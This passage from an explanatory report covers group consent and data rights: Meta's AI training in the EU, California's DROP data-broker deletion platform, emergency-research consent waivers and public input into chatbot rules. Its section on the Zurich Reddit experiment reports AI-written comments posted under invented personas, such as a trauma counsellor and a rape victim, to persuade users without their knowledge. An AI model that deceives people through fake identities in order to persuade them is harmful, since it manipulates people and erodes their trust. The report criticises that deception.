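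Suppose Anna and Berta would each pay 10 euros to keep the platform from learning her exact score. If Berta keeps her data, Anna will sell hers only for 10 euros or more. If Berta sells, Anna loses 6.40 euros' worth of privacy even if she keeps her own data. Selling would then cost her only another 3.60 euros' worth, so she will accept 3.60 euros. Berta reasons the same way. If each expects the other to sell, the platform can buy both women's data for 7.20 euros in total.

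The sisters have lost privacy worth 20 euros to them. If each score is worth 8 euros to the platform, it makes a profit of 8.80 euros, while the sisters are 12.80 euros worse off. The sale destroyed 4 euros of value overall, even though both of them agreed to it. If the sisters had valued their privacy at 5 euros each, the same sale would have created 6 euros of value, and the low price would only have determined who received it.

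The result assumes that the platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers and can count on each sister expecting the other to sell. It also assumes that users understand how much their data reveal about them and don't care what the data reveal about others. If Anna and Berta could make a binding agreement, they would both refuse any offer below 20 euros in total. Two sisters can make such an agreement, like the farmer and the cattle-raiser in Coase's example, but millions of users can't.

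Meta's case differs from the model because Meta paid users nothing and was training a general AI model rather than estimating traits of particular people. The calculation therefore fits targeted advertising better. But it does show that people may accept little money for their data even if they value their privacy. A user whose whole family posts publicly might skip the objection form because her refusal would change so little.

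### Consumer and privacy groups as a proxy

When individual refusals achieve little, an organisation could refuse on everyone's behalf by going to court. Two EU laws make this possible. The GDPR allows countries to let non-profit bodies sue over data protection breaches without instructions from the people affected, and Germany has done so. A 2020 directive on representative actions lets approved organisations seek injunctions and compensation for consumers.

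An injunction works for people who can't be identified, because the organisation seeking it doesn't have to name or sign up anyone. An order to keep non-users' sensitive data out of training would have protected the wedding guest without his knowing about it. Compensation is much harder to win for him, because under the GDPR an organisation needs a person's mandate to claim damages for them. The directive lets each country choose between opt-in and opt-out for compensation claims, but people who live in another country must always opt in, unlike the members of an American class action.

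So far, the actions against Meta's training have won no order to stop it:

| Organisation | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| noyb | Complaint handled by the Irish regulator, June 2024 | Lost in March 2026 |
| Verbraucherzentrale NRW | Urgent injunction in Cologne, May 2025 | Refused, training probably lawful |
| noyb | Letter demanding opt-in consent, May 2025 | Training went ahead without it |
| SOMI | Urgent injunction in Schleswig, June 2025 | Refused as too late |

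SOMI's case shows a danger of relying on a proxy. The court thought the rights of people without accounts were very probably being infringed, but it couldn't help them because the foundation had waited too long. Those people had not chosen SOMI and couldn't have made it act sooner. Meta also disputed that SOMI was entitled to sue, and the court did not decide that question.

Neither German application asked for an order limited to people without accounts. Both challenged the use of data that consumers had published themselves, and raised the situation of non-users as one argument among several. The nationwide class in the Clearview case had a similar problem, since nobody in the negotiations represented only its members. An application limited to non-users would have focused on what is probably the weakest point in Meta's legal position.

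The groups achieved more before the lawsuits. Their complaints in June 2024 added to the regulator's pressure, and Meta delayed training by eleven months. Some changes made in that time, such as the better form and the longer notice, helped only account holders. The output filters and the removal of identifying details also protected people who would never see a form. The DPC probably deserves most of the credit, because it dealt with Meta directly for over a year and could have banned the training.

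Claims for damages might put more pressure on Meta. In August 2025, noyb said it was considering a class action. It calculated that 500 euros, the amount the court awarded Schrems in his own case, for each of at least 274 million EU users would come to about 137 billion euros. If users had to join the action and 1% did, the total would be 1.37 billion euros. A separate competition claim over the use of millions of Facebook users' data has survived an appeal by Meta, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Cut Novel Damages From Facebook Data Claim*. But such cases are slow, and 408 of noyb's 890 cases were still pending in October 2026.

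### A proposed change to the GDPR

EU legislators may soon decide for themselves whether companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, proposed a new article stating that companies can. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states explicitly opposed the article in April 2026. On 21 October they accepted a version of it, now numbered 88bis.

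The proposed new GDPR article is not yet law. The member states' text is a negotiating position, and the European Parliament probably won't settle its own before February 2027. In *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, Ströbele Romero (2026) found the camps in Parliament still far apart. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) distinguishes this proposal from the AI Act amendment that has been in force since July 2026. That amendment postponed deadlines for high-risk systems and added the nudification ban, but it did not add the new article to the GDPR.

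noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the new article a "digital expropriation" and says it would automatically make the processing of personal data for AI lawful, even for people who have never been customers of an AI company. That may overstate the change, since KIberblick describes the article as referring to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interests, which includes the weighing of interests. Many developers already rely on that provision, and the new article would give them a firmer basis for doing so. The right to object would remain, but it would still do little for people who don't know their data are being used.

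The Commission's package also proposed an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that end up in training sets incidentally. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommends adopting both changes. The exception concerns the issue on which the Cologne and Schleswig courts disagreed. If legislators adopted it without further conditions, Meta could use the post about the friend's chemotherapy without her consent, and she would lose the protection that the Schleswig judges thought she already had.

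## One deletion request to every data broker: California's central platform

California law defines a *data broker* as a business that knowingly collects and sells the personal information of consumers with whom it has no direct relationship. A broker may have a person's name, phone number and home address even though she has never heard of the company. She usually doesn't know which company to complain to, unlike someone who appears in a friend's Facebook post.

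The information can harm people. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) mentions a week of data on visits to a Planned Parenthood clinic that sold for $160. It also mentions General Motors drivers whose insurers refused them coverage or charged them more after General Motors sold their driving data to two brokers. Some of the data goes to AI companies. Brokers must now tell the state whether they sold data to developers of generative AI, or shared it with them, in the past year, according to *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy).

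California's Delete Act of 2023 lets a resident send one deletion request to every registered data broker. CalPrivacy built the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) to handle these requests and opened it to the public on 1 January 2026. Brokers had to start processing the requests on 1 August.

### Objecting to 500 brokers one at a time

Since 2020 Californians have been able to tell a company to stop selling their data, but they had to contact each company separately. Suppose there are 500 brokers and each request takes ten minutes. Objecting to all of them takes

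500 × 10 = 5,000 minutes ≈ 83 hours,

or about two working weeks. The DROP form takes less than ten minutes. For someone who values her time at 20 dollars an hour, the cost of objecting falls from about 1,667 dollars to just over 3. If getting out of the brokers' files is worth 50 dollars to her, she will object through DROP but would never have worked through the whole list.

Ten minutes was too low an estimate for some brokers. Gueorguieva and colleagues examined the request procedures of 250 of the 522 brokers registered in 2025. They estimated that 43% of all registered brokers did not give people a way to exercise all their privacy rights, and that 37% demanded proof of identity for requests where the law forbids it. One opt-out form required eight CAPTCHA puzzles in a row. Reporters also found 35 brokers whose deletion pages contained code that kept the pages out of Google's search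 results (Jackson, 2026, *California's Privacy Delete Button*).

Under this system, close to 150 of about 570 brokers reported that no Californian had asked them to delete anything, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*. The lack of requests is poor evidence that people didn't mind brokers keeping their data, just as never opening the opt-out settings is poor evidence that a website owner doesn't object.

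*Authorised agents*, such as Consumer Reports' Permission Slip, DeleteMe and Optery, already offered a partial solution by filing requests on other people's behalf. Gueorguieva and colleagues think such services may partly explain why one broker received more than 29 million requests in 2024, when the median was 3,268. But most of the services don't publish a full list of the companies they contact, so a customer can't easily tell which brokers the service missed. The Delete Act requires DROP to support agents, which should help people who struggle with online forms if they know enough to appoint one.

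### How a request reaches a broker's files

A user first proves that she lives in California, using another state agency's identity service. DROP stores only whether she passed. She then enters details that brokers might hold, such as her name, email address and phone number. She can add her phone's advertising ID, her television's ID or her car's identification number, because some brokers keep records on devices and vehicles.

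DROP turns these details into *hashes*, scrambled codes that are always the same for the same input. A broker downloads the lists of hashes for the kinds of details it holds, hashes its own records in the same way and looks for matches. It has to standardise its records first, because "Ana@example.com" and "ana@example.com" would otherwise produce different hashes. Since each broker searches its own files, the user doesn't have to find the brokers that hold her data.

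If the broker finds a match, it must delete all the information it holds about her that the law doesn't exempt, including anything it has inferred, and tell its contractors to do the same. It then reports one of the results that CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains:

| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| Deleted | The broker found her and deleted its non-exempt data |
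| Exempted | The broker found her but may lawfully keep the data, for example because it comes from public records |
| Opted out of sale | Several people share the details she gave, so the broker may keep the data but not sell or share it |
| Not found | The broker has no data on her, or has data that didn't match |
| Pending | The broker hasn't processed the request |

The original law requires brokers to check DROP at least every 45 days and to process each request within 45 days of receiving it. An amendment that became law in September 2026 shortens both periods to 30 days. A request stays in effect indefinitely, so a broker that obtains the person's data again must delete them in the next cycle and may not sell new information about the person in the meantime. Someone who spent 83 hours making individual requests would not have this guarantee.

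Independent auditors must check every broker's compliance starting in January 2028 and every three years after that. Under draft rules, they would examine deletion logs, test the deletion system and interview staff.

The fines are 200 dollars a day for failing to register and 200 dollars per person per day for failing to delete, according to *From Legislation to Reality Previewing Automated Delete Requests*, a set of presentation slides. A broker that held data on 100,000 DROP users and ignored all their deletion requests could owe 20 million dollars for one day. Staying off the register for a year would cost 73,000 dollars plus unpaid fees and enforcement costs, so a broker that doesn't want to delete anything might prefer not to register. But the text of the law in LegiScan's *CA AB883* (2026) imposes the duty to delete on data brokers in general, not only registered ones, so CalPrivacy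 could try to collect both fines from an unregistered broker it caught.

### Results up to October 2026

PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* (2026) reported that more than 242,000 people signed up in the first eight weeks, far more than the agency had forecast. By early October, over 550,000 people had signed up and more than 650 brokers were registered. That is still only about 1.4% of California's roughly 39 million people.

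Telling the other 98% about DROP is expensive. CalPrivacy's advertisements for it appeared more than 350 million times between January and late June, according to Megan White's *Annual Public & External Affairs Update* (2026). That is over 1,000 times for each person who had signed up by then, and some of those people presumably heard about DROP from the news. Only 20% of consumers in a survey had heard of the agency, according to Lexie White's *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike*.

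Running the system costs less per person. Brokers fund it through an annual fee, which will rise from $6,000 to $9,500 in 2027. If 650 brokers pay the new fee, the fees will raise about $6.2 million, or $11 for each person who had signed up by October.

Lexie White also reports that 30% of registered brokers began processing requests in the first week of August. The main results so far come from CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), published two months after processing started. By then, 99% of users had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100 brokers. That is already far more deletions than most people could have obtained by writing to brokers themselves.

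Those percentages count people, not records, and rely on brokers' own reports. If 100 brokers deleted a user's data, the other 550 may have held nothing on her, failed to match her, claimed an exemption or not yet replied. CalPrivacy has not published the share of requests that produced a match, the number of records deleted, or results for individual brokers. It has promised a review of the first 90 days, according to Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026), but the agency's *Meeting Materials November 5-6, 2026* did not include one when posted in late October.

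Enforcement has mostly targeted brokers that failed to register. CalPrivacy announced in September that a Virginia company would pay $36,400, equivalent to 182 days at the daily rate, and honour DROP requests, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. An Iowa broker settled claims in August that it had failed to register and had demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out.

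It is still unknown whether CalPrivacy will punish registered brokers that don't delete people's data. As of mid-September, the most recent case in the agency's *Board decisions* was dated 27 August, before the first 45-day period had ended. Brokers' representatives have asked for limited enforcement during the first year, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California’s Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*. If the agency agreed, the large fine for ignoring requests would deter very little until the audits begin.

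### Objecting through a browser

Software can also spare people hundreds of forms by repeating their objection for them. Do Not Track was a browser setting that asked every website a person visited not to track them. Websites could legally ignore it, and most did. Kyi and colleagues attribute its failure to weak adoption by browsers and the lack of any way to enforce it, and add that the web's main standards body never made it a standard.

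*Global Privacy Control* (GPC) sends a similar signal, but some US states have given it legal force. In California, businesses must treat it as a valid request not to sell or share the visitor's data. The cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle accusations by California's attorney general that it had ignored GPC, among other violations. Tractor Supply, a chain of farm and garden shops, paid $1.35 million in 2025 over privacy violations that included failing to honour such signals. These cases show that large companies did ignore a binding signal and that doing so has become costly, but they don't show how many other companies comply.

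GPC also needs a browser that can send it. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo offer it, while Kyi and colleagues note that Chrome and Safari do not. California's Opt Me Out Act will require browser makers to include a setting for an opt-out signal. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Particle News' *California Enacts First-in-Nation Browser Opt-Out Law*, and protects browser makers from liability if a website ignores the signal. Users will still have to find the setting and turn it on. Judging by how few website owners change their AI training settings, many users won't send the signal unless their browser does so by default.

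One clear advantage of the signal over DROP is that nobody has to give a name or prove where they live. But the signal reaches only the websites a person visits. A broker that buys a shop's customer list never receives it, because the broker has no contact with the customers' browsers. A DROP request does reach that broker if the broker is registered.

### What one request misses

Finding brokers is now mostly the regulator's job, and its registry is incomplete. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a comparison of four state registries in which hundreds of brokers registered in one state were missing from others. Some of them may not trade in Californians' data, but others have probably failed to register. Brokers also register in January for the previous year's activity, so a company that started selling data in February 2026 need not register until January 2027. Tougher enforcement seems to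 help. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Sees Surge in Data Broker Sign-Ups* (2026) reports that registrations rose steadily after CalPrivacy created a strike force to investigate the industry.

Even a registered broker that follows the rules can fail to find someone's file. If a woman signs up with her current phone number and email address, but the broker filed her under a number she gave up in 2019, the codes won't match and the broker will report "not found". She would see the same result if the broker had no file on her. Adding old addresses and device numbers improves her chances, so people who reveal more about themselves get more complete deletion. People who distrust the state, or who can't prove they live in California, may give up before they reach the form.

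CalPrivacy reduces the risk of supplying this information by storing only the scrambled codes, but this protects phone numbers less well. Brokers must be able to produce the codes themselves, and there are only 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a dishonest broker could scramble every one and see which appear on the list. It would learn that a number's owner had signed up, but not her name. This risk seems modest compared with leaving a full profile on sale, but it is hard to avoid in any system that must recognise people to honour their requests.

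Deletion also works unevenly for people in danger. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe attacks on political and legal officials by people who tracked them using profiles from people-search services. From July 2027, California's judges and state and local elected officials must each receive individual notice that they can use DROP, and government lawyers will be able to sue brokers on their behalf. A woman hiding from a violent former husband will get no such notice, and if a broker ignores her request, she can complain to CalPrivacy but generally can't sue under the Act.

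The largest gap for AI is data that brokers have already sold. The Delete Act covers the broker and its contractors but places no duty on past customers. Another law signed in September, Senate Bill 923, will extend the ordinary right of deletion to data that businesses obtained from brokers and other third parties, according to MLex's *Calif. lawmakers pass bill expanding CCPA deletion rights* (2026). That could cover an AI developer that had bought a person's profile, but she would have to ask the developer directly. The registry shows only that a broker sold data to AI developers, not which ones or whether her data were included, so she would again be sending requests to companies that may not have her data.

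If a developer has already trained a model on her profile, deleting the broker's copy leaves the model unchanged. DROP can keep her data out of later sales, but a model may still infer things about her from data about relatives who never signed up.

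## Research on people who cannot be asked first: emergency medicine and the Reddit persuasion experiment

Unlike a data broker, who can delete a file after someone objects, a paramedic can't undo an injection, and usually can't ask for consent first. A woman who has been convulsing for five minutes can't agree to join a drug trial, and researchers couldn't have asked her a week earlier because nobody knew she would have the seizure. Since 1996, the United States has let researchers run some trials on such patients without consent, under a rule that requires other protections. In 2024 and 2025, University of Zurich researchers also experimented on people without asking them, by posting AI-written comments on Reddit, but with hardly any of those protections.

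### The American rule on emergency research

*Research Without Consent* (2003) reports that American research on resuscitation had essentially shut down for almost four years before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, allowed some trials to go ahead without consent. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) responds to about 90 comments on the proposed rule. Most supported it, but 16 opposed it, and some of those cited Nazi Germany.

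The rule, 21 CFR 50.24, leaves the decision to an institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of research. According to eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, the government's online version of the regulations, the board may waive consent only if all these conditions hold:

- Patients are in a life-threatening situation, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and research is necessary to find out what works.
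- Patients can't consent because of their medical condition, treatment must start before a legal representative could consent for them, and there is no reasonable way to identify likely participants beforehand.
- Taking part offers patients the prospect of direct benefit, and the risks are reasonable given their condition and the standard treatment.
- Researchers could not practicably carry out the trial without the waiver.

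Not being able to identify the patients is therefore only part of one of the rule's conditions. A hospital can't use the rule to test a drug during planned heart surgery, even though the patients will be unconscious, because it can ask for their consent the day before.

Researchers must also consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and where its patients will come from. Before the trial starts, they must publicly disclose its plans, risks and expected benefits. An independent committee monitors the data. If a drug has to work within an hour and the patient's husband arrives after 20 minutes, the researchers should, if feasible, ask for his consent before going ahead. When no legal representative is available, they must try to give another family member the chance to object. They must also inform the patient or family as soon as they can, let the patient leave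 the trial without penalty, and publish the results.

*Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) found 41 trials under the rule by October 2017, or about two a year, with a total enrolment of more than 45,000 people.

### Seizure drugs in the ambulance

One of the most successful trials under the rule, RAMPART, compared two ways of stopping a prolonged seizure. Paramedics could inject lorazepam into a vein, which is difficult when the patient is convulsing, or midazolam into a muscle. Paramedics were to give each patient both injections, one of them a placebo, so that they didn't know which drug the patient was getting.

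The trial enrolled 893 people between June 2009 and January 2011. Seizures had stopped without further drugs by arrival at hospital in 73.4% of the patients assigned to midazolam and 63.4% of those assigned to lorazepam. Midazolam took longer to work once injected, but paramedics could give it several minutes sooner. *Challenges of status epilepticus management in a resource-limited setting*, a later review, interprets the result as showing that midazolam injected into muscle is the best choice for paramedics.

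RAMPART fits the rule well. The trial assigned every patient to an active drug, emergency staff already used both drugs, and the study team usually told patients or their representatives about the trial while the patient was still in the emergency department. The condition about identifying people beforehand is the least clear-cut. About 65% of the patients had a history of epilepsy, so researchers could have asked some of them in advance. But they would have had to contact many people with epilepsy who never needed an ambulance during the trial, and would still have missed the 214 patients with no such history. The trial also recorded 130 repeat enrolments, and the researchers already knew who those patients were.

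### A blood substitute in the hospital

The best-known dispute over the rule concerned PolyHeme, an oxygen-carrying blood substitute made by Northfield Laboratories. Between 2003 and 2006, the company tested it in a trial of 720 badly bleeding patients at 32 hospitals. In the ambulance, patients received either PolyHeme or salt water. *Waiver of Consent in Medical Procedure Research* (Stonecipher, 2007) reports that the PolyHeme group kept receiving the product for 12 hours after reaching hospital, while the other group could receive blood transfusions there.

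Waiving consent is much easier to defend in the ambulance than in the hospital. The standard ambulance treatment was salt water, which doesn't carry oxygen, so it was arguably unsatisfactory. At the hospital, doctors had blood, and within 12 hours some patients' relatives would have arrived and could have consented or refused for them. The Pink Sheet's *FDA's Emergency Research Regs Will Update "Community Informed Consent"* reports that Senator Charles Grassley wanted an investigation into why the FDA had approved a trial that gave patients a blood substitute when real blood was available. The Scientist's *Controversial blood trial continues* cites an earlier open letter from a group of bioethicists to the review boards considering the trial.

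Duke Health reported that PolyHeme did not improve survival and that patients who received it had more heart attacks. A disappointing result doesn't make a trial unethical, because researchers run trials when they don't know the answer. The stronger objection is to the hospital phase, and more consultation would not have answered it. Feldman and colleagues list 2,993 survey responses for the PolyHeme trial, more than for most others.

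Proto (2006) reported that the dispute might also be increasing resistance to a trial of another blood substitute, Hemopure, which had stalled over safety concerns.

### Whom the consultations reached

Most researchers rely at least partly on surveys to consult a community. Feldman and colleagues collected the answers that 27 trials had sent to the FDA, from 42,448 people. Approval depended heavily on the question:

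| What people were asked to accept | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| The trial taking place in their community | 86.5% |
| Their own enrolment | 73.0% |
| Enrolment of a family member | 68.6% |
| Research without consent in principle | 58.4% |

A research team could therefore report strong or lukewarm support for the same trial, depending on which question it chose to ask. The FDA has not said what level of approval is high enough.

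The people surveyed also differed from those who ended up in the trials. Black people made up 16.7% of Americans surveyed but 29.3% of trial participants in the United States whose race was recorded. Men made up 42.9% of people surveyed and 65.6% of participants. Groups with more Black or male respondents tended to approve less, so the surveys probably overstated support among likely patients. (Most of the data covered whole groups, so they don't show how individual Black or male respondents answered.)

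In 1996, the Indian Health Service told the FDA that it accepted waiving consent where relatives were hard to reach, for instance because they had no telephone. But it warned that if a community distrusted research and many of its members would refuse to take part, a waiver would put the harm of unwanted enrolment on that community. The FDA agreed, and said that consultation would deal with the problem. That answer is weaker if consultation underrepresents the groups most likely to object.

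*Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly thorough consultation at six hospitals before a trial comparing two common sedatives in 2,365 patients who needed a breathing tube. Staff surveyed 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms, 156 people came to town halls, and 82 joined small discussion groups. Social media advertisements received 1.2 million views. This cost about $113,000, or $48 for each patient later enrolled, not counting work by the coordinating centre. The researchers used the feedback to revise documents and to train staff in approaching families. In the surveys, 92% of people "agreed with or were indifferent to" proceeding without consent. Separate figures for agreement and indifference would be more useful.

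Other consultation efforts attracted few people. *A comprehensive systematic review of stakeholder attitudes*, which covers emergency research on children, describes a study in which nobody attended a quarter of the focus groups. Only 5% of participants had heard of the trial through consultation or publicity, and the process added a median of 10 months.

### Bracelets that almost nobody knows about

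The rule doesn't require a way to opt out in advance, but the FDA encouraged researchers to help people avoid trials they would object to, and mentioned medical bracelets. The RAMPART trial excluded anyone wearing a tag marked "RAMPART declined". BioEdge's *Trauma Trials Stir Controversy* reported that the only way to opt out of the PolyHeme trial was to wear a blue wristband.

The clearest evidence on whether people know about opt-out bracelets comes from PAMPer, a trial of giving blood plasma to injured patients in air ambulances. The researchers had publicised the trial through radio, newspapers, flyers, websites and random telephone calls. Campwala, Guyette and colleagues later interviewed 93 patients and relatives about enrolments at the Pittsburgh site for *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* (2020). None remembered hearing of the trial beforehand,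 and none had known they could opt out. Some may have forgotten, since the interviews took place a median of three and a half years after enrolment and nearly half the respondents didn't remember the enrolment.

Neither Campwala and colleagues nor Lewis and colleagues report how many people asked for a bracelet, but the number was probably very small. Suppose a trial enrols 500 patients over three years in a region of 5 million people. A resident has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of them. To make sure she isn't enrolled, she would have to hear about the trial, order the bracelet and wear it every day for three years. A central list of refusals would be less trouble for her, but a paramedic couldn't check it for an unconscious patient without knowing her name.

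### What patients thought afterwards

About 90% of people in the PAMPer interviews were glad that they or their relative had taken part, and 88% accepted enrolment without consent in their own case. Approval rose to 95% after the interviewer explained that plasma had improved survival, and fell to 80% when she asked them to imagine that it hadn't. But many respondents seem to have approved of the treatment more than of the experiment, since only 43% agreed with assigning treatments at random, even after hearing the good result.

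The sample probably leans towards satisfied people. It covers 70 of the 169 Pittsburgh enrolments, 32 people refused to take part when telephoned, and only nine of the relatives interviewed had lost the patient. Still, *Attitudes Towards Clinical Research in Acute Illness*, a Swedish survey of about 2,100 people, found similar support in the general population, with 82% saying they would probably or certainly take part in emergency research even if there was no time to ask their relatives.

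Eight of the 93 people in the PAMPer interviews, or 8.6%, would have opted out if they had known how. In the surveys Feldman and colleagues collected, 15.7% rejected their own enrolment. If the 45,000 people enrolled under the rule had similar views, then

45,000 × 0.086 ≈ 3,900 and 45,000 × 0.157 ≈ 7,100,

so researchers may have enrolled several thousand people who would have refused. The FDA wrote in 1996 that it "would not consider" a rule allowing a waiver where people would refuse if asked. It can apply that principle to a community in which most people object, but no rule can apply it to each unconscious patient.

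### AI comments on r/changemyview

People on the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to replies they find persuasive, which makes the forum a convenient place to measure persuasion. The forum had 3.8 million members, according to *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025).

*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) dates the Zurich experiment to between November 2024 and March 2025. The team posted AI-generated replies from dozens of accounts without disclosing the use of AI. The Decoder counts 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about one delta for every 13 comments. Some accounts used invented personal histories, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch, *Experiment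 using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment afterwards. They said they had checked every comment for harm and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it. The moderators informed the members on 26 April 2025 and complained to the university, which had approved the study.

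The faculty's ethics commission replied that it had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The moderators also wanted the university to block publication. The university said that it had no power to do this and that doing so would be disproportionate, because the project produced important insights and the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

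Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, described the experiment as "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Reddit banned the accounts used in the experiment and considered legal action. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reported that the university then promised to review how it assesses such projects, and that the researchers decided not to publish.

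### The experiment against the emergency rule

The American rule did not apply to a Swiss study of online debate, but it is a useful test of how much the experiment had in common with research in an ambulance:

| Condition of the emergency rule | Reddit experiment |
|---|---|
| Life-threatening situation without a satisfactory treatment | Not met |
| People can't consent because of their condition | Not met: they were awake and writing |
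| Treatment must start before a representative can consent | Not met: nothing was urgent |
| No reasonable way to identify likely participants beforehand | Partly met: nobody knew who would post, but every author had an account |
| Prospect of direct benefit at reasonable risk | Doubtful: authors wanted counterarguments, but from people |
| Research impracticable without a waiver | Disputed: labelling each AI comment would have spoiled the test, but asking the moderators would not |
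| Attempts to obtain consent, or a relative's view, in time | None reported |
| Community consultation beforehand | None |
| Public disclosure beforehand | None |
| Independent monitoring of the data | None reported: the team checked its own comments |
| Notice to participants as soon as feasible | The team told the moderators after the experiment, and they told the forum |
| Publication of results | The team shared preliminary findings, then decided not to publish |

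The Reddit experiment comes closest to meeting the rule on identification. In November nobody could have listed the people who would post in February. But once someone had posted, the researchers knew their username and could have messaged them before replying. The RAMPART paramedics also found out who their patients were only at the last moment, but by then the patients couldn't answer a request for consent.

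The American rule for waiving consent in low-risk studies may be a fairer comparison. *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* (Largent, Joffe and colleagues, 2024) lists the rule's main conditions. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, be impracticable without the waiver and not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare. Researchers should also inform people afterwards where appropriate. The rule doesn't require an emergency or a direct benefit, so the Zurich team would have had a better case under it. They would have found the condition on rights and welfare hardest to meet, because a survivor of abuse might confide in a supposed trauma counsellor, and the forum had promised its members a discussion without AI comments.

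The researchers could have recruited volunteers who knew that some replies would come from AI but not which ones, or asked the moderators to post a general notice for the length of the study. Either would have made people more suspicious and probably changed the results, but the study would still have been useful. The moderators had helped other research teams and did not object when OpenAI tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum. The forum's members hadn't individually agreed to that test either, but it didn't involve lying to them.

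The experiment also harmed people who never encountered a bot. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. One member's refusal could not have protected the forum's reputation, even if it had kept the bots out of her own threads.

### Is consultation a form of consent?

Institutions disagree about what consultation should achieve. UT Health San Antonio tells researchers that its board will probably approve a trial if consultation shows "a positive consensus", which comes close to asking for the community's consent. *Use of deferred consent for severely ill children* denies that consultation is community consent or a proxy for individual consent, and Largent and colleagues say the people consulted have no veto.

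The second view is more convincing. Someone who fills in a survey in a waiting room has no authority to consent for a stranger who crashes a car the following year. Most of the people consulted are whoever answered the telephone or came to the meeting, so they are not even a *mini-public*, a randomly selected group that deliberates for a population. Consultation may also win people over without informing them well. Campwala and colleagues cite research in which more consultation was associated with greater acceptance and better recall of the study, but worse recall of its risks, which would be a serious defect in consent.

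Consultation can still be a useful safeguard, because a few thoughtful people can spot some design problems without representing anyone. Largent and colleagues describe a trial of longer dialysis sessions, run with a waiver of consent, that stopped early largely because patients didn't want to stay longer than others at the same clinic. The researchers later concluded that asking more patients beforehand might have led to a better design.

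If consultation isn't consent, enrolling the patient needs another justification, which under the emergency rule is mainly the prospect of direct benefit. The FDA pointed out that doctors routinely treat unconscious patients who can neither agree nor object. Enrolling such a patient in a trial is comparable only if the trial's treatment is also a reasonable choice for that patient, as it was in RAMPART. In PolyHeme's hospital phase, a doctor thinking only of the patient might well have given blood instead.

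Members of the public draw a similar distinction. In a South African survey of nearly 700 people, *The acceptability of delayed consent for prehospital emergency care research*, 69% accepted enrolment without permission if the study offered the patient direct benefit, but 45% did if it could help only others. Support was 73% when the patient's life was in danger and the research would help future patients with a similar condition, so people do not always insist on a personal benefit.

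The Zurich researchers justified their experiment by its value to society, a kind of benefit that persuaded fewer people in the survey. The moderators could not have consented for the users either, but they could have suspended the forum's rules and warned its members. Anyone who objected could then have stopped posting until the study ended.

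## Public input into how AI models behave: Collective Constitutional AI and its successors

A chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use is much harder to avoid than a single Reddit forum. When a landlord asks a chatbot how to get a tenant out, the answer affects the tenant, who may never have used one. The developer can let each user adjust the chatbot's tone or politics, but the tenant can't change the settings in the landlord's account. The decision about how a model should behave is therefore indivisible. Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried asking samples of the public what the rules should be.

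### Who should have a say

According to the *all-affected principle*, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, so the tenant would have a say as well as the landlord. In a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which in turn depends on who gets to vote.

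A company deciding whether its chatbot may write campaign messages aimed at individual voters can't list the people entitled to decide until it knows what the decision will be. Allowing the messages would affect everyone who receives one, in any country that holds elections, while forbidding them would mostly affect campaign staff, who would lose a tool. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Since almost any question could come up, he concluded that nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything.

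A narrower principle gives a say only to the people a rule binds, as a law binds citizens. A chatbot's rules mainly bind its users, so the tenant is again left out.

A survey can represent eight billion people more easily than a royalty fund can pay them, because a survey needs only a fair sample. With a random sample of 1,000, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points whether the population is 10 million or 8 billion. The hard part is drawing the sample, because everyone needs a known chance of selection and no list of the world's people exists. Researchers often recruit from panels of online volunteers instead, which exclude people without internet access.

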